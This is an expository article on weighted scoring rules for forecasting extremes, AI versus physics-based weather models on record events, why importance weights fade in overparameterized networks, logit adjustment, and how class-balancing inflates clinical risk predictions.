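Lerch and colleagues then tried the scores on forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Their baseline model predicts each quarter from the previous few, with constant uncertainty. A more flexible version lets the relationships and the uncertainty change over time. Two other models predict growth and inflation jointly with unemployment and interest rates. Over all quarters, the flexible version of the baseline had the best CRPS and logarithmic score for both growth and inflation, whether it was forecasting the current quarter or four quarters ahead.

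When they kept only the tenth of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation, the flexible model did worse than the baseline in every comparison. All four models also appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. The baseline's CRPS, for example, was 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter. This is hard to believe of any forecaster, which suggests that selecting the quarters this way distorted the scores. With the threshold-weighted CRPS, the flexible model was again the best in most comparisons, and current-quarter forecasts again looked better than distant ones. However, the differences between models were mostly less statistically significant than under the ordinary CRPS, and a tenth of the period is only about 11 quarters.

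### Repairing scores for single-number forecasts

Many forecasts consist of a single number, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature. Taggart found a way to emphasise extremes when scoring these forecasts without causing the dilemma, though Lerch and colleagues had seen "no obvious way" to do so. He starts from the fact that squared error is consistent for the mean, which is the equivalent of being proper for single-number forecasts. If a forecaster reports x, the outcome is y and the penalty is (x − y)², she minimises her expected penalty by reporting the mean of her probability distribution for y.

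Taggart's method splits the squared error into one part for ordinary values and another for extreme ones. Suppose many investors can each buy an asset at a different price θ, and each buys if the forecast x is above that price. If the asset turns out to be worth y, an investor has made a mistake only if θ lies between x and y, and the mistake costs the difference between y and θ. Adding up these costs over all prices and doubling the total gives (x − y)². To emphasise extremes, the evaluator adds up only the costs for investors whose price is above some threshold a. Forecasting the mean still minimises the expected cost for each of those investors, so it also minimises the expected total.

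He illustrates the split with 10,000 simulated cases and two forecasting systems. System A makes small errors when the outcome is below 10 and larger ones above it, while system B's errors have the same typical size everywhere. Their mean squared errors, 4.14 for A and 4.02 for B, are not significantly different. Values below 10 contribute 0.61 to A's error and 2.65 to B's, while values above 10 contribute 3.53 to A's and 1.36 to B's. B is clearly the better choice for someone who cares about high values, but the ordinary score does not show this. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, mention a real case in which a score of this kind showed that meteorologists forecast extreme temperatures better than automated guidance did.

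The method penalizes false alarms more than misses, which matters when forecasts aren't perfectly honest means. With a threshold of 20, the extreme part of the squared error is 25 if the forecast is 15 and the outcome is 25, but 75 if the forecast is 25 and the outcome is 15. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the penalty for a false alarm is always three times the penalty for the miss that mirrors it. This is because the investors who failed to pay between 20 and 25 for something worth 25 missed an average gain of 2.5, while those who paid between 20 and 25 for something worth 15 lost an average of 7.5. Biegert and colleagues warn against treating the factor of three as an estimate of real harm. For a heatwave or a flood, a miss may well do more harm than a false alarm.

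### Do the weighted scores gain anything?

A proper weighted score doesn't reward exaggeration, but that doesn't make it better at finding the best forecaster. Lerch and colleagues doubted that weighting helps much with that. Suppose one of two competing forecasts is the true distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests from 1933, shows that the most powerful way to tell them apart at a given rate of false positives is to add up log f₁(y) − log f₀(y) over all the observations. That sum is the difference between the forecasts' unweighted logarithmic scores. A weighted score discards some of the evidence that ordinary days provide about which forecast is right.

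In one simulation, the true distribution was normal and the rival forecast had heavier tails. When the comparison focused on the far tail, a test using the plain logarithmic score detected the better forecast much more often than tests using weighted scores did.

They also found that with too little data, the weighted scores can favour a forecaster who plays down extremes, which is the opposite of the forecaster's dilemma. They drew 100 observations from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared two imperfect forecasts, one that was half right about the tail and one that left the heavy tail out. As they raised the threshold, the scores favoured the second forecast more and more often. If none of the 100 observations exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast put above it, and the forecast that put less there scores better.

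Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that the Neyman–Pearson argument may not address the user's problem. A bank forecasting large losses may not mind if its model is wrong about large gains. It needs to know which forecast is right about losses, when either could be wrong elsewhere. For that problem, they prove that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test of any weighted score that evaluates forecasts only in the region of interest, and that no other test with the same false-positive rate has higher worst-case power.

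Their simulations include two forecasts that are equally far from the truth, one wrong about low values and the other about high values. Unweighted scores rightly don't separate them, because neither is better overall. Scores weighted toward high values favor the forecast that gets those values right. Holzmann and Klar found a similar pattern in eight years of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns. A symmetric model and one that allowed for skewness did about equally well on the plain logarithmic score, but the skewed model was significantly better on large losses and the symmetric one did better on gains.

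I would not call this a contradiction, since each side has a correct theorem about a different choice.

Someone who must choose one forecast for every purpose should use the unweighted score, but someone who will act only on extremes has good reason to use a weighted one. Neither theorem removes the small-sample problem, so scoring with a very high threshold requires very many cases.

### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

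Weather forecasting has tested these ideas in practice on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues reported in Science Advances in 2026 that AI weather models were worse than a physics-based model at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They scored the forecasts only where a record occurred. Zhang also co-wrote the paper by Biegert and colleagues, which compares several scores on the same forecasts.

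The physics-based model in that paper is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models are GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. All four forecast the weather of 2022 up to ten days ahead. A record was a value beyond any seen at that place in that month from 1979 to 2017. The results for heat records over land were as follows.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that did not occur | Predicted records per actual record | Share of Taggart's score due to false alarms |
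|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |

HRES predicted about 50% more records than occurred, while the AI models predicted far too few. Developers usually train AI models of this type to minimise squared or absolute error, which pulls their forecasts towards the middle of the range of possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can be more extreme than what actually happens.

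When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, HRES generally came first, as in Zhang's earlier study. Under Taggart's score, which includes false alarms, HRES was clearly the worst of the four at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. Most of the difference came from poor calibration. Once they corrected for that, the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Taggart's score is also not neutral, because it favours forecasts of the mean, which training on squared error produces.

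Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to remove that advantage. They converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, using the fit that best matched the observations while keeping the forecasts in the same order, and then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS. The resulting score measures how useful a forecast could be after correction, not how good it was when issued. On monthly records in 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable and lead time. On the 2022 data, HRES came first at short lead times, and results were mixed at longer ones.

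A more direct solution is to compare models that issue probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. For record heat three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the ensemble's. A standard statistical correction improved the ensemble's score by only 14%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2.

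These results cover one year and only heat over land, so they don't show whether the same is true for wind or cold. But they show that the AI systems' advantage on record heat didn't come from forecasting too many records, because WeatherNext2's forecast probabilities implied almost exactly as many records as occurred. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI models generally fail beyond the extremes in their training data.

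### Training on a weighted score

A score can also serve as a training loss. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds*, trained simple statistical models to correct wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They first used the CRPS multiplied by a weight that rose with the observed wind speed. On the strongest winds in the test data, this model's CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained without the weight. But it predicted strong winds far too often, as the formula for outcome weights implies, and its Brier score for whether strong winds would occur was 18% worse over all the test data.

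They then trained on the threshold-weighted CRPS. Forecasts of extreme winds improved, but forecasts of moderate winds got worse, even though the score is proper. A proper score guarantees only that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. These models could produce only simple bell-shaped curves cut off at zero, and if no such curve fits both moderate and extreme winds, giving more weight to one makes forecasts of the other less accurate.

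Wessel and colleagues reduced this drawback in two ways, by training on a mixture of the weighted and ordinary scores and by combining the forecasts of two separately trained models. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and makes the shape of the weight function tunable, so the designer can choose how much accuracy on moderate winds to give up.

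## Weighting rare examples in training, and why the effect can fade

Many neural networks, unlike the simple wind models that Wessel and colleagues trained, are flexible enough to fit every training example, rare or common. In such networks, extra weight on rare examples can have a large effect early in training and almost none by the end.

### When the training data have the wrong mix

Suppose a car will do 10% of its driving at night, but night driving makes up only 1% of its training data. A plain average over the training data gives night errors a tenth of the importance they will have in use. Importance weighting corrects this. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting case x in use and q(x) its probability in the training data. For any loss f(x),

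average of f under p = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = average of (p/q) × f under q.

Each night example therefore gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each day example a weight of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. With these weights, the average loss on the training data is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in use.

The correction works only if every kind of case that occurs in use also occurs in the training data, since weighting can't make up for missing examples. The right answer for a given input must be the same in training and in use. Someone has to know the ratio p/q, and Kimura and Hino note that it becomes much harder to estimate when the two distributions differ greatly. If the training data already have the right mix, the ratio is 1 everywhere and no correction is needed.

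Even a correct weight on inputs doesn't change the best prediction for each input, as in the flood example. The weight matters when the model can't make the best prediction for every input, or has too little data to find it.

### Effective sample size

Weights also make an average less reliable, because a few cases can come to dominate it. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

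The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average, assuming the loss varies about as much among rare cases as among common ones. If all the weights are equal, it is the actual number of cases. If 100 of 10,000 driving examples have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0.91, it is about 5,500.

Suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 examples are rare but that rare cases will make up half of the model's inputs in use. Each rare example then needs a weight of 500 and each common one a weight of about 0.5, which reduces the effective sample size to 40. If the model gets 3 of the 10 rare examples and 1% of the common ones wrong, its estimated error in use is 15.5%. One more error on a rare example would raise the estimate to 20.5%, while one more error on a common example would raise it by 0.005 percentage points. A single mislabelled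 or atypical rare example could therefore change which of two models looks better.

Kimura and Hino describe a common remedy, which is to raise each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in this example become about 22 and 0.7, and the effective sample size rises to about 5,300. But the rare examples then supply only 3% of the total weight, instead of the half they should. Another remedy replaces q in the ratio with a mixture of q and p, which caps the weight. Both remedies give up some of the correction to make the estimate more stable.

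### Models that have errors to trade

A hospital might screen patients with one blood measurement and flag those above a cut-off. Of the patients with readings between 6 and 7, ten are healthy and two are ill. A cut-off of 7 misses the two ill patients, and a cut-off of 6 raises ten false alarms. With equal weights, 7 is the better choice. Once each ill patient counts more than five times as much as a healthy one, 6 is better. The model can adjust only the cut-off, so it has to misclassify some patients, and the weight determines which ones.

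A network given hundreds of other measurements might classify all twelve patients correctly. The weights would then have no effect, because there would be no errors to trade off against each other and any weight multiplied by a loss of zero is zero.

However, many boundaries can separate the same training examples, and they will classify new patients differently. The weights could still influence which of these boundaries training reaches.

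### The argument for separable data

A dataset is linearly separable if some straight boundary puts every example on the correct side. In a simple case, each example has a single measurement x, the common example nearest the rare class is at −1, and the rare example nearest the common class is at +1. The classifier computes a score s(x − c), where c is the boundary's position and s is the score's steepness, and predicts the rare class when the score is positive. A correctly classified example's margin is the size of its score, which for these two is s(1 − c) for the rare example and s(1 + c) for the common one.

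The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−margin)). For large margins it is almost exactly e^(−margin). With a weight of w on the rare example, the total loss is then about

w e^(−s(1 − c)) + e^(−s(1 + c)).

For a given steepness, the boundary with the lowest loss is at

c = −(log w)/(2s).

A weight of 100 moves the boundary towards the common example, to −0.46 when s is 5 but only to −0.046 when s is 50. Training keeps increasing s, because a steeper score lowers the loss on both examples once they are on the correct side. The boundary therefore drifts back to the midpoint whatever the weight.

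Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the general result for unweighted training in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When gradient descent is run on linearly separable data with a loss that has an exponential tail, the parameters grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator. This is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, and an older method, the support vector machine, computes it directly.

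The effect can fade because the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. If one example has a margin of 20 and another 25, the first has about 150 times the loss of the second. If further training doubles both margins, the ratio rises to about 22,000. A fixed weight on the second example can therefore outweigh the first at one stage of training, but not indefinitely. The final boundary depends on where the examples are, so copying an example or multiplying its loss doesn't move the boundary.

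The theorem covers linear classifiers trained indefinitely by gradient descent with a small fixed step. Soudry and colleagues stress that other optimisers, such as Adam, can reach a different boundary. Convergence is also extremely slow. The margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising s from 5 to 50 in the example would take more than 10^19 times as many steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, describes late training as mostly increasing the size of the parameters while slowly changing their direction.

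### What happened in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in nonlinear networks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted the loss for one class relative to the other at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), and recorded the fraction of test pictures that each network classified as dogs.

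Early in training, the fraction followed the weights closely. By the end, the two had no clear relationship, and all the networks without regularisation were between 80% and 85% accurate. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a given test picture, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison slightly overstates the agreement among the weighted models, because each of their predictions was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some random variation. Still, changing the weight by a factor of thousands seems to have affected the predictions no more than changing the random seed.

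They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise whether two sentences had the same meaning. But the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Someone who stopped at the usual point would still have seen a large effect.

Byrd and Lipton also tested three common additions to training:

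- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights.
- Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, did not.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, seemed to preserve the effect. A deeper network still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but not when they removed the normalisation.

The first two results fit the argument above, since L2 regularisation stops the scores from growing and dropout doesn't. Byrd and Lipton could not explain the third, because the networks with batch normalisation still produced very large scores.

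They then created a real imbalance by removing most of the pictures of one class. The network predicted the other class too often, and weights that exactly offset the imbalance didn't fix this. Removing examples changes which points lie near the boundary, and weighting the remaining examples can't restore the missing ones. For large datasets, they suggest discarding some common examples instead of weighting.

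Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated much of this on a smaller scale. The cat-and-dog networks trained with different weights converged after about 230 epochs. On two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate, logistic regression still favoured the more heavily weighted class after 10,000 epochs, while a small neural network separated the crescents under every weighting. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect when the classes were the same size, but not when one class was rare. This is discouraging for anyone designing rare-case bonuses, although the result comes from three runs per setting and one regularisation strength.

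### From fixed weights to changing ones

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the maximum-margin result to weighted losses. For a linear classifier on separable data, they proved that any fixed, positive weights lead to the same boundary at the same logarithmic rate. The weights affect only a constant in the bound on the remaining distance. That constant is smallest when each example's weight matches its importance to the final boundary, and the examples closest to the boundary are the most important. Extra weight on rare cases can therefore speed up training, but only if those cases are near the boundary.

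They also proved that weights do affect the final solution when a linear classifier can't separate the data. The part of the data that no straight boundary can separate has a single best solution, which depends on the weights just as the hospital's cut-off did, but in more dimensions.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing the weights during training often fails to avoid the problem too. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is training on the plain average of the losses. "Generalized reweighting" includes any method that multiplies each example's loss by a weight, even one that changes at every step. Group DRO, which keeps increasing the weight on groups with high losses, is one such method.

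The proof for linear models with squared loss uses the fact that the gradient for each example is a multiple of its input. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero, and one training example that requires 3a + 4b = 25. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, but every gradient step moves the parameters along the direction (3, 4), and the only solution in that direction is a = 3, b = 4. Weighting the example changes the length of the steps, not their direction, so training reaches the same solution.

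With several examples, each step is a combination of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, training can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example, so any reweighting that brings the training error to zero ends at those parameters. Zhai and colleagues trained a model with 784 parameters on six handwritten digits (five zeros and a one). Plain training, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

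They extend the result to very wide networks with squared loss, if the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. As the width grows, the outputs of the weighted and unweighted networks on any new input become arbitrarily close. For the logistic loss, they prove that reweighted linear models reach the maximum-margin boundary, but they could not prove the same for wide networks without regularisation, because the proof treats a wide network as almost linear in its parameters, and this approximation fails when the parameters grow without limit.

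### Where the assumptions fail

All these theorems hold only if the model can fit the training data almost perfectly and is trained long enough to do so. The proofs for wide networks also concern networks whose internal features barely change during training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently.

A large language model that makes about one pass over its training text meets neither condition. The same opening words can have many continuations, so even the best possible model would have a loss well above zero. The model also sees most passages only once, so training can't gradually reduce their loss towards zero. Training has to trade errors on one kind of text against errors on another, so weights should still affect the result. This follows from the theorems' assumptions rather than from an experiment on such a model, but it fits with how long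 the weights continued to matter in Byrd and Lipton's BERT models. The theorems apply better to a large network that makes many passes over a small dataset, which is where designers most often worry about having too few rare examples.

Designers can also limit the model's ability to fit the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting in last-layer retraining, where a designer keeps a network's learned features and retrains only its final layer. If this layer has fewer parameters than there are examples, it generally can't fit them all, so the choice of weight matters.

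### Stopping early and regularising

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examined what weights do before their effect fades. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

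They explain the delay with a simplified model that replaces the network's features with freely adjustable numbers and cross-entropy with squared loss. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the table of training labels. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the distinction between common classes shows up √R times as strongly as the one between rare classes. The gap between learning the first and last distinctions, as a fraction of the time needed for the first, is therefore

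√R − 1.

The last distinction takes about 3.2 times as long to learn as the first when R = 10, and 10 times as long when R = 100. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency reduces these ratios to about 1.1 and 1.3, and the gap never exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, however rare the rare classes are. Training still reaches the same final solution with or without the weights.

The simplified model contains no pictures, so it can't predict accuracy on new ones. In the experiment, accuracy on rare test digits rose much earlier with weights, but the size of the benefit depended on which digits were rare. When 0 and 1 were the rare digits, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start, probably because they are easy to tell apart.

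Stopping early preserves the effect of the weights but makes it depend on the stopping time. Regularisation has a similar drawback. In the two-example problem, a penalty that held s at 5 would keep the boundary at −0.46 for a weight of 100. A stronger penalty that held s at 2.5 would put the boundary in the same place for a weight of 10. The effect of a weight chosen to reflect how much rare errors matter therefore also depends on the strength of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton asked whether there was any principled way to choose the penalty or the stopping time for this purpose.

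The regularisation penalty also has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a regularised wide network still achieves a training loss below a small number ε, its outputs differ from the unweighted network's by at most an amount on the order of √ε. For the weights to matter, the designer therefore has to accept a noticeably worse fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues also cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods rarely beat plain training on real applications, even with early stopping.

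### Changing the margin instead of the weight

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) instead move the boundary directly in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. They start from balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class. Because every class counts equally in this average, each example from a rare class counts for more than each example from a common one. The best prediction under balanced error is the class with the highest P(y | x)/π, where P(y | x) is the probability of class y given the input and π is the base rate of that class.

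A classifier's logits are the scores that it turns into probabilities. Dividing a probability by π is the same as subtracting log π from its logit, so a designer can train the classifier normally and then predict the class with the highest value of

logit of y − τ log π(y),

where τ is an adjustable strength, normally 1. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 1% and the classifier gives a patient a 5% chance of having it. The adjusted comparison is 0.05/0.01 = 5 for ill against 0.95/0.99 = 0.96 for healthy, so the prediction is "ill". With two classes, the rule is to predict the rare one whenever its probability exceeds its base rate, just as Gooley's basketball scoring made an underdog worth picking.

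Menon and colleagues also build the adjustment into the loss, which for an example of class y becomes

log[1 + Σ (π(y′)/π(y))^τ × e^(logit of y′ − logit of y)],

with the sum running over all the other classes y′. An ordinary class weight multiplies the whole logarithm. Here the ratio of base rates is inside it, so a rare example needs a larger lead over a common class to reach the same low loss. With base rates of 99% and 1%, the lead has to be log 99, or about 4.6 points, larger than it would be for two equally common classes.

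But 4.6 points is a fixed amount, and it matters less and less as the scores grow. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, added offsets fade late in training just as weights do. A factor that multiplies the score does not. Their loss for two classes combines all three:

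ω × log(1 + e^(ι − Δ × margin)).

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an added offset and Δ is a multiplying factor, and each can differ between classes. As the parameters grow, only the ratio of the two Δ values affects the direction of the boundary. In the two-example problem, suppose the rare example has Δ = 1/2 and the common one has Δ = 1. The boundary then settles at −1/3, twice as far from the rare example as from the common one, and further training doesn't move it back.

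The factor has the opposite effect at the start of training. When all the scores are zero, each example's gradient is proportional to its Δ, so a Δ of 1/2 acts like a weight of 1/2 on the rare class. Kini and colleagues therefore add an offset that favours rare classes until the factor begins to do so. They report that this combination outperformed earlier losses on standard imbalanced datasets.

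Changing the tail of the loss can also make the effect of weights last. Zhai and colleagues mention a proposal to replace the exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin. If the loss in the two-example problem is 1/margin, a weight of 100 puts the boundary at −0.82 for any s, because increasing s shrinks both losses by the same factor.

These methods can improve results on rare classes while making results on common ones considerably worse. The 2023 paper *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* compares logit adjustment, drawing every class equally often during training, and doing both. It reports accuracy on a version of the CIFAR-100 picture dataset in which the most common class has 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. All three approaches also used the paper's own method of altering the training pictures.

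| Method | All classes | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling of classes | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Compared with equal sampling, logit adjustment gained 7.9 percentage points on rare classes and lost 1.9 on common ones. Each method is meant to correct the whole imbalance, so using both corrects it twice. Adding equal sampling to logit adjustment gained another 5.3 points on rare classes but lost 13.7 on common ones. The test set has equal numbers of every class, so the average score hides much of that loss. If the classes were as unequal in use as in training, the loss on common classes would far outweigh the gain on rare ones.

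The base rates in the training data may also be the wrong offsets, because a trained network's bias towards common classes may not match them. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the bias from the network's average predictions. Applying this correction to existing methods raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist, both large imbalanced datasets.

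The small number of rare examples is a more basic limit. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes the examples of each class look the same in training and in use. Ten pictures of a rare animal can't show all the poses and backgrounds in which it will appear, so a network may misjudge new pictures even with a perfectly chosen offset. Zhai and colleagues' theorems show that the final solution depends on the training examples and the starting point even when it doesn't depend on the weights, so they recommend collecting more data or starting from a model pretrained on a large dataset.

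## What extra weight on a rare outcome does to predicted probabilities

People often act on a classifier's predicted probability, not just its yes-or-no answer. A doctor may refer a patient to a cancer surgeon if a model puts her risk above 10%, and a fire service may station crews according to how many fires it expects. Giving the rare outcome extra weight in training can make these probabilities several times too high, even when the classifier ranks cases as well as it would without the extra weight.

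### Four ways to balance the classes

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 ill patients and 1,900 healthy ones. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to make the two classes equal in size by changing the data. One, random undersampling, keeps the 100 ill patients and 100 random healthy ones. Another, random oversampling, draws repeatedly from the ill patients until there are 1,900 ill records, most of them duplicates.

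SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, invents new ill patients. It takes an ill patient a, finds the five ill patients most similar to her, picks one of them, b, at random, and places a new record somewhere on the line between the two:

new record = a + λ(b − a), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

If patient a is 50 years old with a 20 mm tumour and patient b is 60 with a 40 mm tumour, a λ of 0.3 gives a patient aged 53 with a 26 mm tumour. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) count more than 34,000 works that cite the method.

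The fourth way leaves the data alone and multiplies the loss on each ill patient by a class weight, here 19.

### Inflated risks and a lower threshold

Weighting one outcome by w changes the best probability to report for it from p to p′ = wp/(wp + 1 − p), which multiplies the odds by w, as it did for the flood forecaster. Undersampling and oversampling have the same effect, with w equal to the factor by which they change the ratio of ill to healthy records. In the hospital's case, w is 19.

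| True risk | Risk the balanced model should report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

A classifier that calls a patient ill when p′ exceeds 50% is therefore calling her ill when wp > 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + w).

With a weight of 19 that threshold is 5%, which is the base rate, as it was with logit adjustment. The hospital could make the same decisions by training without a weight and flagging every patient whose risk is above 5%. It could also recover the true risk from the balanced model by dividing the odds by w again:

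p = p′/(p′ + w(1 − p′)).

A reported risk of 68%, for example, becomes 0.68/(0.68 + 19 × 0.32), or about 10%.

The distortion can be very large for very rare outcomes. A systematic review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, describes a model whose developers gave a weight of 124/125 to people who had died by suicide and 1/125 to everyone else. If that model follows the formula, its predicted risk is 50% for someone whose risk in the data was 0.8%.

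All of this assumes a model that can represent the true probabilities and learns them under either weighting. Real models don't fully meet this assumption, so it takes experiments to find out how large the inflation is and whether the extra weight improves the model in any way.

### What clinical studies found

These studies measure a model's ranking of patients separately from its calibration. They measure ranking with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. For calibration, they use the calibration intercept, which is the amount to add to the logarithm of the model's odds to make its risks right on average. A negative intercept therefore means that the risks are too high. If balancing multiplies the odds by w, the intercept should be about −log w.

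Van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained logistic regression models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using the patient's age, the tumour's size and the number of small growths in it. The training set had 2,695 women, of whom 518 had a malignant tumour, and the test set had 674. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without balancing. Balancing moved the calibration intercept from close to zero to between −1.32 and −1.50, a range that includes the formula's prediction of −1.44.

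At a threshold of 50%, the unweighted models caught only about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Either balancing the data and keeping that threshold, or lowering the threshold to the base rate of 19% without balancing, raised the first figure to about 70–75% and reduced the second to 74–78%. Moving the threshold therefore helped as much as balancing. In a separate benchmark, Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees, and found that a threshold tuned on the training data did better than SMOTE on the geometric mean of the two success rates.

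The inflated risks matter when a doctor chooses her own threshold. Suppose she refers women whose reported risk is above 30%. With the balanced ovarian model, she would be referring women whose actual risk is above about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues counted correct referrals and subtracted a penalty, set by the threshold, for each unnecessary one. At thresholds of 30% and above, using the balanced models scored worse than referring nobody.

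They also ran simulations in which the outcome affected 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. At 1%, the balanced models had median intercepts of −4.5 or lower, where the formula gives −4.6. No balancing method systematically raised the AUC, and undersampling often lowered it.

Hospitals increasingly use models more flexible than logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six learning algorithms, each with four imbalance corrections and with no correction. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 scenarios. In every scenario, the uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones. When 2% of patients had the outcome, correction worsened the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19. A model that predicted zero risk for every patient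 would also have scored 0.02.

The effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. When 2% of cases had the outcome, every correction raised the AUC of random forests and support vector machines but lowered that of XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. In a case study of deaths after admission to intensive care, with 976 patients for training and 33,122 for testing, every corrected model overestimated the risk.

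In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) studied real clinical problems on a larger scale, using ten datasets with 605,842 patients in total. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the class balance changed. Outcome rates ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%. Ranking did not improve, with a median change in AUC of −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The median Brier score got worse by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

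Undersampling clearly improved the AUC in one case, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. But the forest's Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and it did worse on a measure that puts more emphasis on false alarms among flagged cases.

### Why the damage varies so much

The averages hide a pattern in Andersen and colleagues' results. These are the Brier scores for four of their models.

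| Prediction and model | Original data | Oversampling | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of sepsis, gradient boosting | 0.067 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.226 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 0.027 | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.184 |
| Low blood sugar, random forest | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.118 |

The coronary model's intercepts matched the formula almost exactly. With 11.1% of patients ill, balancing should give an intercept of −2.08, and the three methods gave −2.05, −2.08 and −2.12. Oversampling barely affected the random forest.

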